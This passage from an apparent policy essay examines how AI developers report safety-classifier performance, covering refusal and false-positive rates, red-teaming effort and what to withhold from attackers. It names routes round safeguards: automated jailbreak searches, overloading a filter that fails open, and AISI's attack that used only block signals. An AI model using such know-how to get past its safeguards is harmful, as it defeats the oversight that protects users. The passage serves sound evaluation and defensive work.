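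| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests, allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The miss rate fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the classifiers alone. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests alongside the percentages, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

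Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They could see which stage of the safety layer had blocked each attempt, which makes their failure to find one more informative than if they had seen only refusals. The result would be more informative still if the number of hours they worked had been reported.

OpenAI reports the effort behind part of its own automated red-teaming, which used the equivalent of about 200,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours. This testing found new jailbreaks that helped with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. GPU-hours measure effort only roughly, because a more efficient attack method can find more jailbreaks with the same computation.

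OpenAI discloses different figures for the moderation classifier it offers to other developers. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each of 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like AUC, this area summarises performance across all thresholds, but it also depends on the share of harmful items in the test. The service returns a yes-or-no flag, but the document doesn't give the flag's miss rate or false-positive rate. The tests date from September 2024, so they are a poor guide to how the classifier handles newer kinds of content.

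Anthropic also reports how much capability users lose when classifiers block them, which a false-positive rate doesn't measure. According to *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 in areas where its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. Anthropic's two research papers on Constitutional Classifiers report counts, thresholds and red-teaming effort.

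Classifiers that companies sell to online platforms need similar reports. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that makers of software for detecting new child sexual abuse images have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses, because there are fewer than five commercial products, buyers are few and switching is expensive. Outsiders can't easily do these analyses themselves, since possessing the test images is illegal. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for a classifier of this kind.

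### What to withhold from attackers

Some details would help attackers more than readers, including the weakest cell of a coverage table, the text of missed items, and detailed descriptions of what a classifier looks for. Publishing these would show attackers what to try. A developer can fix a weakness first and then publish the results from before and after the fix.

Publishing most of the report form, including total counts, intervals, hardware, funding and the date of the threshold, gives an attacker almost no help. The time-out rule is more sensitive, because someone who knows that a layer lets messages through when its check fails could try to overload it. Rapidflare disclosed in a public post that its system behaves this way, although it deliberately hides from users which filter blocked a message.

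Secrecy also protects classifiers less than developers may hope. AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers required only information about whether the system had blocked each input, which users of a service can usually see.

OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards and keeps a fuller report internal, partly to avoid helping attackers. It also gave outside testers more access than ordinary users have. This is a reasonable compromise if the testers can publish their own conclusions. Otherwise, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the testers found.

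A developer can also make a private test easier to verify by publishing a hash of the test items and the threshold before running the test. An auditor who later receives the items and threshold can confirm that the developer didn't change them after seeing the results.
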